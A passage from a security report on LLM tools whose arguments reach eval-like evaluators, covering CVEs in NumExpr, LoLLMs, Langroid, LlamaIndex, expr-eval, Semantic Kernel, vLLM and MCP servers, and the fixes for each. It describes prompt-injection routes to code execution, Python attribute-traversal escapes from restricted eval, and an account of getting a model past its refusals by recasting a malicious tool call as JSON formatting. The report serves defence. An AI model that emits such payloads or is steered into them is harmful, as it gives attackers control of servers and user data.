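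A later version does this. It still rejects the three punctuation marks, but it rejects double underscores only when they surround a name, as in Python's internal attributes. After a dot, it allows only `real`, `imag` or the rest of a number. The table shows how both filters handle a few harmless strings.

| String | Filter of August 2023 | Later filter | Arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `2*(3+4)` | accepts | accepts | yes |
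| `a__b / 2` | refuses | accepts | yes, with a variable |
| `1.0j` | accepts | refuses | yes, an imaginary number |
| `open('notes').read()` | accepts | refuses | no |
| `open('notes.txt').read()` | refuses | refuses | no |

The first filter rejects the last string because of the dot in the file name, and accepts the one above it because `read` begins with `r`. The placeholders would prevent either string from opening a file in NumExpr, but the results show that searching for characters is a poor test of what an expression means.

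The new filter also rejected harmless input, including some column names in pandas, a data-analysis library that uses NumExpr for queries. An intermediate version, 2.8.6, rejected numbers in scientific notation such as `4.0e-9`. Because of these problems, some users stayed on versions before 2.8.5, which had no filter. The maintainer added a setting to turn the filter off, either for one call or through an environment variable. The environment variable affects every call that doesn't specify the setting, so a company that uses it to keep its pandas code working may also remove the filter from a calculator in the same program.

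Several participants, including the maintainer, thought the proper solution was to use Python's `ast` module, which turns a string into a syntax tree without running it. The maintainer had done this in an unfinished new version of NumExpr, but he was maintaining the old one in his spare time and did not have time to rewrite it. One user instead wrote a separate parser, to run before `evaluate`, that accepts only NumExpr's operators and functions. It too initially rejected `4.0e-9`. Rejecting a valid expression is inconvenient, but it is safer than letting harmful code through, as an incomplete deny-list can.

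### Later calculators

LangChain made the same assumption about SymPy, another mathematical library. Safety's *PyPI* (2024) describes CVE-2024-46946, in which an experimental chain for symbolic maths passed untrusted input to a SymPy function that also uses `eval`. LangChain's later source code requires developers to state explicitly whether that chain may handle dangerous requests.

The fault also turned up in Composio, which supplies tools to AI agents. A researcher credited as Aftersnows, of the 360 Vulnerability Research Institute, reported that the Calculator class in Composio's local "Mathematical" tool did not restrict its input. In the attack scenario, someone gives the model a malicious formula, and the agent framework passes it to the calculator, which runs the code in it, possibly with the server's privileges. LangChain received a report of the same attack path in January 2023.

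LLMMathChain is still available in a package for older components, but LangChain has deprecated it in favour of an implementation that uses tool calling. The example in LangChain's *LLMMathChain* shows a model passing `551368 / 82` to a calculator tool as an argument named `expression`. Whether this is safe still depends on the evaluator the tool uses.

For each of these calculators, one successful run shows that a request could lead to code execution, but not how common such flaws are. Researchers publish the calculators they break, and nobody counted the safe ones or the LangChain applications that offered the chain to strangers. Three public reports in under three weeks suggest that the flaw was easy to find, but all three concern one program. Harang's talk provides somewhat broader evidence. His team had helped test and secure dozens of systems, and he lists remote code execution through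 `eval` among the plugin flaws it had seen in practice, though he doesn't say how many systems had it.

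## Case reports: evaluators that were meant to be restricted

Some developers saw the danger of `eval` from the start and limited what an expression could do. They removed the names of dangerous functions, checked the expression against a list before running it, or passed it to a library advertised as a safe way to evaluate mathematics. Each approach has failed in software that takes its arguments from a language model.

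### Removed names: LoLLMs

LoLLMs is an open-source program that gives users one interface to many language models. One of its tools was a function called `calculate`, with a single string parameter described as a math expression. Slightly shortened, the code was:

```python
def calculate(expression: str) -> float:
    try:
        # the math module's contents, without internal names
        allowed_names = {k: v for k, v in math.__dict__.items()
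                         if not k.startswith("__")}
        return eval(expression, {"__builtins__": None}, allowed_names)
    except Exception as e:
        return str(e)
```

The second and third arguments of `eval` are dictionaries where Python looks up the names in an expression. Python normally also finds built-in functions, such as `open` and `len`, but setting `__builtins__` to `None` removes them. The third argument supplies only the contents of the `math` module, such as `sqrt` and `pi`. A comment in the original code described this as evaluating the expression "safely".

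| Expression | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `sqrt(16)` | 4.0 | `sqrt` is in the math module |
| `round(0.15*240)` | error | `round` is a built-in function |
| `open('notes.txt').read()` | error | `open` is a built-in function |
| `(2).__class__` | the class `int` | there is no name to look up |

The restriction blocks the call that opens a file, but it also blocks a rounding operation that a user might well want. The expression in the last row is harmless by itself, but it is the first step of an escape from the restriction.

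A Python expression can reach an object by name or, after a dot, as an attribute of another object. The dictionaries control only the names. Real Python, a tutorial site, points out in a lesson on this problem that everything in Python is an object, even an empty string, and that every object has an attribute that leads to its class. The class's attributes lead to the class it inherits from and eventually to `object`, the ancestor of all classes. From `object`, an expression can get a list of the classes that inherit directly from it, including some that Python loaded for its own internal use. One of these can load modules, and one of Python's standard modules runs operating-system commands.

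An attacker can therefore start from a number or an empty pair of brackets and never use a forbidden name. The code above does exclude names that begin with two underscores, but only from the contents of the math module. It does not check the attributes in the expression.

In *Anatomy of an LLM RCE*, Reiner (2024), of the security company CyberArk, used a well-known route of this kind to execute commands on a server running LoLLMs. *CVE-2024-6982 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes the same route.

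Python programmers had known about the weakness since at least 2005. That year, a member of Python's mailing list suggested that the documentation explain the benefits of setting `__builtins__`. Bethard (2005), in *Turning String into Numerical Equation*, replied that the documentation was probably vague because nobody wanted to advertise restrictions that "no one can guarantee" to be secure. Batchelder, in *Eval really is dangerous*, later disputed the claim that an empty dictionary of global names makes `eval` safe.

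Until March 2026, Python's documentation did not explicitly warn that overriding `__builtins__` does not secure `eval`. StanFromIreland (2026), in *Warn that overriding __builtins__ for eval is not a security mechanism*, argued that the existing text misled users by suggesting they could ignore the general warning about `eval`. That text may help explain why the developers of LoLLMs thought their calculator was safe.

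### Getting the expression past the model

An attacker with a working expression still has to get the model to write it into a tool call. LoLLMs described its functions in a system prompt, an instruction added to every session, and told the model to request a function by writing JSON in a marked block of its reply. Reiner made three attempts with an OpenAI model, which his post calls GPT-4 Turbo in one place and GPT-4o in others.

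He first asked for an ordinary calculation and then for the escape expression as a second one, but the model did not call the calculator for the second. He then asked the model directly to output the JSON for the call, and it refused. Finally, he presented the same task as a request for help with formatting JSON. The model wrote the formatted text, and LoLLMs ran the expression in it.

The third attempt succeeded partly because of how LoLLMs looked for tool calls. Its code searched the model's reply for blocks marked as function calls, blocks marked as JSON and unmarked blocks. It parsed any valid JSON in them and, if the JSON named an available function, called that function. The program therefore could not distinguish an example written for the user from a request to run the calculator. A separate field for tool calls, which the large providers' interfaces have, would probably have kept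 the formatted JSON as plain text, though it would not have made the calculator itself any safer.

Reiner thinks the refusals probably came from OpenAI's safety training, and that the model did not recognise the last request as an attack. The text was valid JSON, and judging whether a text is valid JSON is a different task from judging whether it is arithmetic.

Three attempts with a model from 2024 are weak evidence of how often such requests succeed, and Reiner reports no repetitions. `calculate` ran the expression once it arrived, so only the model's refusals had kept the first two attempts from running code on the server. Reiner notes that LoLLMs works with many models and that each would need different prompting. Switching to a more compliant model would therefore have made the calculator less secure, even with its code unchanged.

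The LoLLMs developers have since fixed the flaw, but it is unclear in which version. Kodem's *CVE-2024-6982* quotes a description that puts the fix in version 9.10 but also lists every version before 11.0.0 as vulnerable, so 11.0.0 is the safer version to rely on.

### Lists of what an expression may do: Langroid and LlamaIndex

Langroid is a Python framework for building applications on language models. In its LanceDocChatAgent component, the model fills in a query plan object. One of its fields, `dataframe_calc`, holds a calculation on a table of data. A harmless value might be `df["price"].mean()`, which averages a column.

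The plan is more structured than a single free-text argument, but its `dataframe_calc` field is still text that the framework is designed to run. According to *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, Langroid passed this field to an evaluator in pandas, the data-analysis library. An attacker who got the model to write a malicious expression there could take over the host machine. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) opens with this flaw as an example of an attack in which the model is a necessary step.

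People who analyse tables want to select, group and sort, and in pandas these operations are method calls on an object. A small arithmetic grammar would therefore have been of little use, and Langroid's developers could not simply forbid calls and attributes. In version 0.53.15, released by May 2025, they added a filter that, according to the advisory, deals with "the most common attack vectors". They also added warnings to the documentation.

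They made the same repair to a second component, TableChatAgent, which had the same fault. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025) rates that flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and says it matters when untrusted people supply the input, as in a public application.

The second repair lasted about eight months. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026), dated 2 February, describes two mistakes in the filter. A function that checked literal values returned `False` when it found an invalid one, instead of raising an error to stop the process. The filter also did not block Python's special attributes. By combining these attributes with permitted table methods, an attacker could get back to `eval` and run any code.

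The first mistake illustrates King's objection to validation. A function that only reports whether a value is acceptable relies on its caller to act on the result, whereas a parser that fails leaves the caller with nothing to run. The second mistake repeats the weakness of the LoLLMs calculator. The filter allowed only approved methods, but it allowed any special attribute that its developers had not thought to block. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25481* rates the bypass at 9.6 and lists 0.59.32 as the first fixed version.

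LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to collections of data, had a function called `safe_eval` that was also supposed to check code before running it. NVD's *CVE-2024-3098 Detail* records that the validation was insufficient and that prompt injection could lead to code execution. The flaw bypassed the fix for an earlier one from 2023. Snyk's *Improper Control of Generation of Code ('Code Injection') Affecting llama-index-core package* (2024) credits Yahia Hachemi with the discovery and lists version 0.10.24 as fixed.

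HiddenLayer's *safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* reports another way around the restrictions in version 0.10.29 and later, by which time the functions were in a package labelled experimental. They permitted only functions on an allow-list, but the list included `pandas.read_pickle`, which loads Python objects from a pickle file. Loading such a file can run code that its author has put in it. An attacker could exploit this through LlamaIndex's Pandas Query Engine, which has a model write pandas code to answer questions about a table.

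Here the check worked as designed. The expression called a permitted function, and the harm came from what that function could do with its argument. An allow-list permits whatever its most powerful function can do, so someone has to examine every entry. This is quick for `sqrt` but a large job for a data library with hundreds of functions, some of which read files or accept other functions as arguments, and new releases can make the review out of date.

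HiddenLayer scores this flaw at 7.8, lower than the calculator flaws, because it assumes an attack requires local access and some action by a user. Besides getting the model to write the call, the attacker has to make a prepared file available to the program.

### A trusted library: expr-eval

expr-eval is a JavaScript library for evaluating mathematical expressions. npm's *JavaScript Expression Evaluator*, its page in the main registry of JavaScript packages, calls it a "safer and more math-oriented alternative" to JavaScript's own `eval`. The claim has some substance. NumExpr hands the string to Python's `eval`, but expr-eval has a parser with a grammar of its own.

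An application can pass the library an expression together with an object that contains the values of its variables. For example, `Parser.evaluate('6 * x', { x: 7 })` returns 42. The grammar also allows function calls, and the library looks for functions in the same object as the numbers. Bobby, a developer who raised the problem with the maintainers, gave a harmless demonstration:

```javascript
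const expr = parser.parse('foo()');
expr.evaluate({ foo: () => 'called' });   // returns 'called'
```

This is the basis of CVE-2025-12735, but accounts differ on what an attacker needs to exploit it. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, writes in its impact summary that influence over the library's input fields is enough. In its technical description, it writes more narrowly that the attacker defines functions within the variables object. According to NVD, the official description at first required "a crafted variables object". On 20 November 2025, CERT/CC widened it to include the use of a member of that object.

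An attacker who controls both the expression and the object can supply a harmful function and call it. An attacker who controls only the expression can succeed only if the application has already put something dangerous in the object, such as a helper function that runs commands. An attacker who controls only the object needs the application's own expression to call what they put there. They also can't put a function there if the data arrives as JSON, which can contain numbers, text and lists but no functions.

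LangChain's JavaScript calculator supplied no object at all. In the copy of its code on the distribution service jsDelivr, the central line is:

```javascript
return Parser.evaluate(input).toString();
```

The evaluator receives only `input`, which is the model's argument, so the argument alone does not meet the conditions of CVE-2025-12735. The tool's description specifies an expression "that could be executed by a simple calculator", but as with the Python version, only the evaluator could enforce this restriction.

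An older flaw is a greater concern for this calculator. When an object lacks a property, JavaScript checks the object's prototype, another object that many objects share. An expression that can reach a prototype may gain access to functions that the application never supplied, or change how other objects in the program behave. A 2021 report described such a flaw in expr-eval, later numbered CVE-2025-13204. According to CERT/CC, an attacker needs only access to the expression interface to execute code. A model's argument provides that access, so by that account it would be enough.

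This conclusion comes from reading the calculator's code alongside the advisory, and CERT/CC does not report an attack on LangChain's calculator itself. However, Wiz's *CVE-2025-12735* mentions a challenge from a 2022 hacking contest that demonstrated code execution through the expr-eval library.

A third flaw, in the library's `toJSFunction()` method, followed in June 2026. The method turns an expression into a reusable JavaScript function. According to Corgea's *CVE-2026-12866*, it writes the parsed expression out as JavaScript source and passes that to `new Function`, which compiles it much as `eval` does. Developers use the method because compiling a formula once is faster than interpreting it each time, but it loses the main advantage of a separate parser because the expression becomes a string of code again. LangChain's calculator did not call this method.

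| Flaw in expr-eval | What the attacker must control | Is the argument to LangChain's calculator enough? | Status of the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-13204, shared prototypes | the expression | yes, according to the advisory's description | fixed in the release of January 2024 |
| CVE-2025-12735, functions among the variables | the variables object, or an expression that can use a harmful function already in it | no | fixed from 3.0.1 |
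| CVE-2026-12866, compiling to JavaScript | the expression or the variables, where the program calls `toJSFunction()` | no | the advisory covers only the original package |

The original package, expr-eval, has no fixed release for any of the three flaws. Its last version dates from September 2019. Yarn's *expr-eval-fork* explains that the prototype flaw was fixed in expr-eval's repository, but nobody published the fix to the registry, so another developer published a fork, a separately maintained copy. For the second flaw, OSV's *GHSA-jc85-fpwf-qm7x* (2025) still listed no fixed version of expr-eval when it was updated in September 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12866* (2026) lists all versions as vulnerable to the third.

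The description of the fork's version 3.0.0 advertised "code injection security fixes", but MITRE's *CVE-2025-12735* (2025) lists that version as vulnerable. CERT/CC tested 3.0.1 and found that it fixed the problem, and Fluid Attacks' *expr-eval-fork* lists 3.0.1 to 3.0.3 as safe. The fix added an allow-list of functions and requires developers to register any others, so putting a function in the variables object is no longer enough to make it callable.

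Applications don't get these fixes automatically. More than 250 packages depend on expr-eval, according to an npm figure cited by CERT/CC. They include a JavaScript implementation of LangChain, and their maintainers have to switch to the fork or replace the library. n8n, a workflow automation platform, released its own fixed versions. As a workaround, Bobby's team passed only numbers, text and true-or-false values to the library, but its automated audit still failed because of the advisory. LangChain's JavaScript reference (*Calculator*) still includes a calculator class, so users need to check which evaluator their installed version contains.

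The severity scores don't reliably indicate whether a particular calculator is at risk. In MITRE's record, CISA rates CVE-2025-12735 at 9.8, assuming that a stranger can attack over a network. OSV's copy of GitHub's advisory gives a score of 8.6, based on local access. Each score could be right for some application, but neither reflects whether the application passes any variables.

### The handbook's safe alternatives

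*Plugin Vulnerabilities*, the handbook section that uses the phrase "type confusion" for these failures, advises developers never to use `eval` on user input. Its three "Alternative Safe Solutions" are SymPy's `sympify`, the NumExpr library and Python's `ast.literal_eval`, but the first two call `eval` themselves.

SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics that can simplify, differentiate and evaluate expressions. Its `sympify` function converts text and other values into SymPy objects. The help text reproduced in SymPy Gamma's *sympify* contains the warning "this function uses eval, and thus shouldn't be used on unsanitized input". The text also lists `long`, a number type found only in Python 2, so the warning is many years old. More recent source code, in PyFemtet's *Source code for sympy.core.sympify*, still contains the warning.

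Programmers were recommending `sympify` as a replacement for `eval` in 2013 as well. In a discussion titled *We know Python's eval() is evil*, a participant named Krastanov called such suggestions "misguided" from a security standpoint because the two functions are basically the same. The `evaluate=True` setting in the handbook's example call controls whether SymPy simplifies the result. It is not a safety option, though it might look like one.

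The flaw in LangChain's experimental chain for symbolic maths came from SymPy's `sympify` function, according to Safety. The developers had used `sympify` in a way that its documentation warned against. Miggo's *CVE-2024-46946* lists versions 0.1.17 to 0.3.0 of the package as affected.

The handbook describes NumExpr as "type-safe". This is true of the numbers it computes with, but NumExpr passes the string to `eval` even with the 2023 filter.

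`ast.literal_eval`, by contrast, accepts only literals, which are values written directly, such as `36`, `'hello'` or a list of numbers. Astral's *suspicious-eval-usage (S307)*, the documentation of a tool that finds risky code, recommends it for reading a number that a user types and notes that it raises an exception for anything other than a literal. This protects against function calls but also rules out `0.15*240`. The handbook notes that the function supports no operators, so it cannot replace a calculator's evaluator.

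A developer who wants to use a ready-made library has to find out how it works internally. The *Security* page for math.js, another JavaScript mathematics library, is unusually helpful. It discloses that version 3 and earlier used `eval` to compile expressions, and it lists the riskiest functions in the library's expression language, including two that can override built-in behaviour. A developer building a calculator on math.js can disable those functions before the calculator accepts input from a model.

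The handbook's main recommendation is better than the alternatives it lists. The program parses the expression into a syntax tree with Python's `ast` module, rejects every kind of node except numbers and chosen operators, and computes the result from the tree. An attribute access such as `(2).__class__` produces a node that isn't allowed, so the program rejects it before anything runs.

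## Case reports: plain values that became code

Parsing an argument into a syntax tree suits a calculator, whose users are supposed to write operators. A hotel search that takes a city name needs no operators, and almost any text is an acceptable value. That text can still run as code if the tool pastes it into a line of code, or if the software that converts the model's output into typed values does so by evaluating it.

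### A city name in a search filter

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building AI agents. In a May 2026 post, Microsoft's security researchers described how a single prompt could start a program on the machine running a Semantic Kernel agent. The flaw, CVE-2026-26030, affected versions of the Python package before 1.39.4.

The researchers built a hotel finder to demonstrate it. The agent kept its hotel data in Semantic Kernel's in-memory vector store, which stores each record with a list of numbers representing its meaning so that a program can find records similar to a query. If a user types "Find hotels in Paris", the model calls a tool named `search_hotels` with the parameter `city` set to `Paris`. The tool filters the hotels by city and then finds the ones that best match the query.

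Semantic Kernel wrote the filter as text, putting the model's value between quotation marks in a line of Python, and then passed the text to `eval`. For Paris, the line was:

```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

This small function takes a record, `x`, and returns whether its city is Paris. Semantic Kernel also pastes in the field name `city`, but takes it from the developer's tool definition.

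Some ordinary city names break this design. The apostrophe in L'Aquila closes the quotation early, and Python reports a syntax error. The value `Paris' or 'a' == 'a` also closes the quotation early, but what follows is valid Python:

```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris' or 'a' == 'a'
```

Since `'a'` always equals `'a'`, the function now returns true for every hotel. Su and Wassermann's online shop had the same problem with `2 OR 1=1`. The formal definitions of injection fitted the calculator badly, but they suit this filter because an outsider fills only one gap in it. Under Ray and Ligatti's definition, `Paris` is part of a closed value and the `or` is code. An attacker can do more than list every hotel by replacing `'a' == 'a'` with a function call.

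Semantic Kernel's earlier filters took the field and the value as separate arguments, as in `equal_to("category", "AI")`. In a June 2025 post, Microsoft (2025) presented lambda expressions as the replacement for these filters and called them "type-safe". That description is reasonable for a lambda that a developer types into a source file, where an editor can catch mistakes. In the hotel finder, the framework composed the lambda after the model had supplied the city, so no editor could check it. The earlier filters are closer to the parameterised calls that NVIDIA recommends.

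### Why the existing check failed

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen that a filter might contain harmful code. Before running a filter, Semantic Kernel parsed it into a syntax tree, required it to be a lambda expression, and searched the tree for forbidden names such as `eval`, `exec` and `open`. It then ran the filter with Python's built-in functions removed.

According to Microsoft, the researchers' expression got past the safeguards for several reasons. The test for a lambda checked only the outermost node of the syntax tree, and a lambda's body can contain any Python expression. The list of forbidden names lacked four that the researchers used, including those of a method that loads modules and a function that runs operating-system commands. Removing the built-in functions did not stop the expression, because it started from an empty tuple and followed attributes, much as in the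 attack on LoLLMs.

The researchers also noticed that the search checked names and attributes but not square brackets, a gap they didn't need. In Python, brackets fetch an item from a container, so they would help an attacker only after the expression had reached a dictionary that held the forbidden object. Microsoft's description of brackets as another way to reach a forbidden attribute is therefore slightly too broad.

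In the demonstration, the researchers told the model to search for hotels with the malicious value as the city. The model made the call, and the Windows calculator, `calc.exe`, opened on the machine running the agent. Microsoft says only that it used "a local model" and does not report how many attempts the researchers made, so the success rate is unknown. The researchers have published the vulnerable agent as a practice challenge, so others can repeat the attack.

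Microsoft (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.9 out of 10 in its official record, but also rates exploitation as unlikely and lists no known attacks. The record describes an attack through an application that lets users submit whole filter strings over a network, which is a different route from the one in the post. One answer in the record states that the attacker must be authenticated, but another states that the attacker need not sign in. Whether sign-in is required depends on the application, because the framework does not control who may use an agent.

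### Repairing the filter and repairing the pasting

Microsoft describes a repair in four parts, all of which examine the finished filter:

- An allow-list of node types permits comparisons, Boolean logic, arithmetic, literals and similar constructs.
- An allow-list of functions limits which calls the filter may contain.
- A deny-list of attributes blocks the ones that lead from a value to its class and on to other classes.
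- A rule on names permits only the lambda's own parameter, `x`, so the filter cannot refer to `eval` or to a module.

The filter now has something close to a small grammar. Its weakest part is the deny-list of attributes. An allow-list of the record's own fields, such as `city`, would be stricter.

None of these rules stops a value from closing the quotation. The filter that matches every hotel contains only comparisons, an `or`, some literals and one permitted attribute, so it fits the new rules. Microsoft's later source code fixes the pasting as well, by passing the value through Python's `repr` function:

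```python
# before, in essence
f"lambda x: x.{name} == '{value}'"

# after, in essence
f"lambda x: x.{name} == {repr(value)}"
```

`repr` turns a string into a Python literal, adding suitable quotation marks and escaping characters where necessary. It puts `L'Aquila` in double quotation marks, so the apostrophe is treated as an ordinary character. The table shows the results for four values. The third column gives the results under the four rules without `repr`.

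| Value of `city` | Original check | Four rules on the filter | Value inserted with `repr` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Paris` | hotels in Paris | hotels in Paris | hotels in Paris |
| `L'Aquila` | syntax error | syntax error | hotels in L'Aquila |
| `Paris' or 'a' == 'a` | every hotel | every hotel | no hotels |
| `' or open('notes.txt').read() or '` | refused | refused | no hotels |

With `repr`, the last two values are treated as names of cities that don't exist. This change makes the tool safer and also fixes the search for L'Aquila. By contrast, stricter filters in front of an evaluator often reject legitimate input, as NumExpr's did.

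Returning every hotel does no harm in a hotel finder, but disabling a filter that separates customers' records could expose one customer's records to another. Semantic Kernel returns only records that satisfy every filter, so a separate filter that the developer has written would still apply even if the model's value had disabled the one for `city`.

A program can also avoid composing code. The source file allows a filter to be a string or a function, so the framework could have created a function that compares `x.city` with a variable holding the model's value. Python would then never parse the value as code.

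The developers seem to have added the four rules over several releases. Release notes collected by NewReleases show that version 1.39.2 "inversed the filter logic", which probably means that the developers replaced a deny-list with an allow-list. Miggo's *CVE-2026-26030* describes the change in 1.39.4 only as the addition of the blocked attributes, and GitLab's advisory describes it similarly. If the allow-list came first, it was not enough alone, since Microsoft counts every version before 1.39.4 as vulnerable. A commit list on Morph records another "refinement" of the filter on 12 March 2026, the day before the developers prepared version 1.41.0. It is unclear which release introduced `repr`, so a developer who relies on it would need to check the installed code.

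Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* dates the fixed release to 10 February 2026 and the public advisory to 19 February, so users had nine days to upgrade before the flaw became widely known. Upgrading doesn't reveal whether someone had already exploited the flaw. To check, Microsoft recommends looking for unexpected programs or network connections that the agent's process started while the vulnerable version was in use.

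### A file path that stayed a file path

The same post describes a second Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-25592, in which a plain argument led to code execution even though no evaluator interpreted it as code. It affected the .NET version of Semantic Kernel before 1.71.0.

Semantic Kernel has a plugin that runs Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. A helper function, `DownloadFileAsync`, copies files from the sandbox to the machine where the agent runs. The developers had mistakenly marked this function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where to save the file. An attacker could get the model to create a harmful script in the sandbox and download it to the Windows Startup folder, so that it would run the next time a user signed in.

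The argument was a valid path and the program treated it as one, so neither a grammar nor `repr` would have helped. The harm came from where the path pointed. Semantic Kernel's developers stopped marking the function as a tool. For programs that call it directly, they also added a check that resolves the path to its full form and then requires it to be in a permitted folder.

### When the converter evaluates: vLLM

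vLLM is an open-source program that runs language models on a server. A model's tool call begins as generated text, so vLLM needs a parser to turn it into a structured request, and offers different parsers for different models. The one for Qwen3-Coder, a model for programming tasks from the Chinese company Alibaba, contained the flaw CVE-2025-9141.

Such a parser has to give each value a data type. If the model writes `36`, the tool could expect either a number or text, so the parser checks the tool's schema. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), the Qwen3-Coder parser passed the model's text to `eval` when the type was unknown.

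An attack was possible only if the server's operator had turned on tool calling with `--enable-auto-tool-choice` and selected this parser with `--tool-call-parser qwen3_coder`. The parameter's type also had to be missing from the schema or be one that the parser did not recognise. A developer can easily omit the type by accident, because JSON Schema does not require it. Where an application's users can send their own requests to the server, they could probably omit the type or supply an unrecognised one on purpose, since the request includes the tool definitions.

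The attacker then had to get the model to write code as the parameter's value. The advisory lists this as a condition of the attack and gives no figures for how often attempts succeed.

In LangChain's and LoLLMs' calculators, the code ran in the tool. In vLLM, the flaw was in assigning the argument's type, and the code ran before any tool received the argument. An attacker could therefore have used a weather lookup tool just as well as a calculator, provided one of its parameters had no recognised type. A check inside the tool would have come too late, as would a rule that a person must approve each tool call. The code would also have run on the server that hosts the model, which may not be the machine where the application and its tools run.

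Using `eval` to convert values can give wrong results even without an attacker. The table compares it with `ast.literal_eval`, which parses only Python literals.

| Text from the model | `eval` | `ast.literal_eval` |
|---|---|---|
| `36` | the number 36 | the number 36 |
| `[1, 2, 3]` | a list of three numbers | a list of three numbers |
| `Paris` | error | error |
| `2024-10-15` | the number 1999 | error |
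| `open('notes.txt').read()` | opens the file, returns its text | error |

The date is a subtraction when read as Python. A converter, unlike a calculator, only has to handle literals. When `ast.literal_eval` raises an error, the program can keep the value as text, which is correct for the city, the date and the attempted file access.

Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* reports that vLLM's developers added the parser in July 2025 and released the fix on 20 August, the day the flaw became public. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) lists versions from 0.10.0 to before 0.10.1.1 as affected, so the flaw was in released software for only a few weeks.

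The severity score is 8.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the impact as important rather than critical because an attacker needs a login. It also describes the trigger slightly differently, as "complex data types", which would include a properly declared list. OSV's text is probably the better guide because it is more specific about how the program reaches `eval`. GitLab files the flaw under deserialisation, the rebuilding of objects from text, so a search of MITRE's catalogue for eval injection would miss it.

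### Converters and calculators in MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets separate programs, called servers, offer tools to applications built on language models. A developer can add a calculator to an application by connecting it to someone else's server, without reading the server's code.

One such server, MCP Calculate Server, passed mathematical expressions to `eval` without adequate checks before version 0.1.1. The title of GCVE's entry, *CVE-2026-44717*, describes the flaw as "Prompt Injection to RCE" (remote code execution). The entry was published on 15 May 2026, more than three years after the first public report on LangChain's calculator.

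A flaw disclosed on 25 August 2026 affected QWED-MCP, a tool that checks answers by deterministic methods instead of trusting the model. One of its functions takes two strings, an expression and its claimed result, such as `0.15*240` and `36`. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55546* (2026), versions before 0.2.1 passed both strings to SymPy's `parse_expr`, which uses `eval` to turn text into a mathematical object.

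The claimed result is often just a number, but the function treated it as an expression, which gave an attacker a second place to put code. If the function had accepted only numerical results, Python's `float` could have converted them and rejected everything else, but symbolic answers such as `2*x` need a grammar. QWED-MCP changed the strings only by replacing `^` with Python's `**`, which gives `2^3` its usual mathematical meaning but doesn't limit what else the strings can contain.

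The flaw has a score of 9.8, although QWED-MCP does not include the function in its default list of tools. A model connected to the server in the usual way could not call the function. The risk was to developers who used it in their own programs and passed it text from a model or a stranger.

### A dictionary read back as an object

A conversion can be unsafe even if it never calls `eval`. LangChain can serialise its objects as text and later read them back. It marks a stored object with a dictionary that contains the key `lc`. According to LangChain's advisory on CVE-2025-68664, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), the serialisation functions did not escape this key when it occurred in ordinary data. If a user's dictionary contained the right entries, LangChain wrote it out unchanged and later read it back as one of its own objects.

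Like the apostrophe in the hotel search, the key separated data from instructions but could also occur in the data. The data also had the correct type throughout, as LangChain expected a dictionary and received one.

According to the advisory, the most common attack route is through two fields that accompany a model's response, `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`. An attacker can influence these fields by prompt injection, and some of LangChain's streaming functions automatically serialise them and read them back. A developer could therefore be vulnerable without calling the serialisation functions directly. Because the fields are part of the model's response, not tool arguments, the case is closely related to type confusion in tool use but is not an instance of it.

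The consequences were narrower than in Semantic Kernel or vLLM. An attacker could name an environment variable, a setting that often holds a password or an access key, and LangChain would put its value into the data. The attacker could also create objects with settings of their choice. LangChain already restricted these objects to classes from its own trusted packages, but creating some of them could trigger network calls or file operations. The program in the advisory's example prints an OpenAI access key. In a real attack, the application would still have to show or send the secret to the attacker.

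OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives a severity score of 9.3 and lists langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the fixed versions. LangChain's developers repaired the escaping, so an ordinary dictionary with an `lc` key now stays a dictionary. By default, the reading functions now accept only classes on an allow-list and no longer load secrets from the environment. They also refuse Jinja2 text templates by default, because these can run Python code. Developers can switch Jinja2 templates back on, but the advisory warns against doing so for untrusted data.

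## Surveys of published flaws and code: how common the fault is and how well it is repaired

Researchers found the flaws in the case reports one at a time, in programs they had some reason to examine. Other teams have looked for the same pattern in bulk, by sorting published vulnerabilities or scanning the source code of many programs.

### Published flaws that need a model

Ma and colleagues began with the 230 open-source components listed by Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software, and found 2,888 distinct vulnerabilities in them across three public databases. Five researchers classified the vulnerabilities independently and discussed their disagreements. Their aim was to separate flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a language model from conventional flaws that happen to occur in AI software. For example, a library that runs code hidden in a model file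 is vulnerable even before a model generates any output.

Of the 2,888 flaws, 41 (1.4%) can be exploited only through a language model. Another 75 affect software built on language models, but an attacker can exploit them without the model. The team judged the remaining 2,772 unrelated to language models. The true number may be higher than 41 because the team left out doubtful cases. However, an earlier collection gave a similarly small share, 11 of 1,229.

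In 20 of the 41 flaws, including the one in LangChain's first calculator, a program runs code or an expression that the model wrote. This is the closest available count of type confusion, but it is rough because it includes tools whose developers intended the model to supply code. Three more flaws, including the one in vLLM's tool-call parser, are in how programs parse or dispatch a model's output. Of the rest, seven involve database queries generated by the model, seven involve the model choosing a tool or writing its arguments, and four involve a program displaying unsafe content from the model.

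The databases rate 21 of the 41 flaws (51.2%) as critical. Ma and colleagues report that this share is higher than in other collections, but the abstract and body of their paper give different margins. In the abstract, it is 15.5 percentage points higher than for flaws in AI software that need no model, and 30.3 points higher than for conventional flaws. In the body, the differences are 28.8 and 35.1 points. A higher share is to be expected, since about half of the 41 flaws let an attacker run code, which gets a high severity score in any kind of software.

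### How well AI agents repair the flaws

LangChain, NumExpr and Langroid all released fixes that turned out to be incomplete. Ma and colleagues tested how well AI coding agents do this kind of repair. Their experiment cannot show whether agents do better than human maintainers, because they used the official fix as the standard for success.

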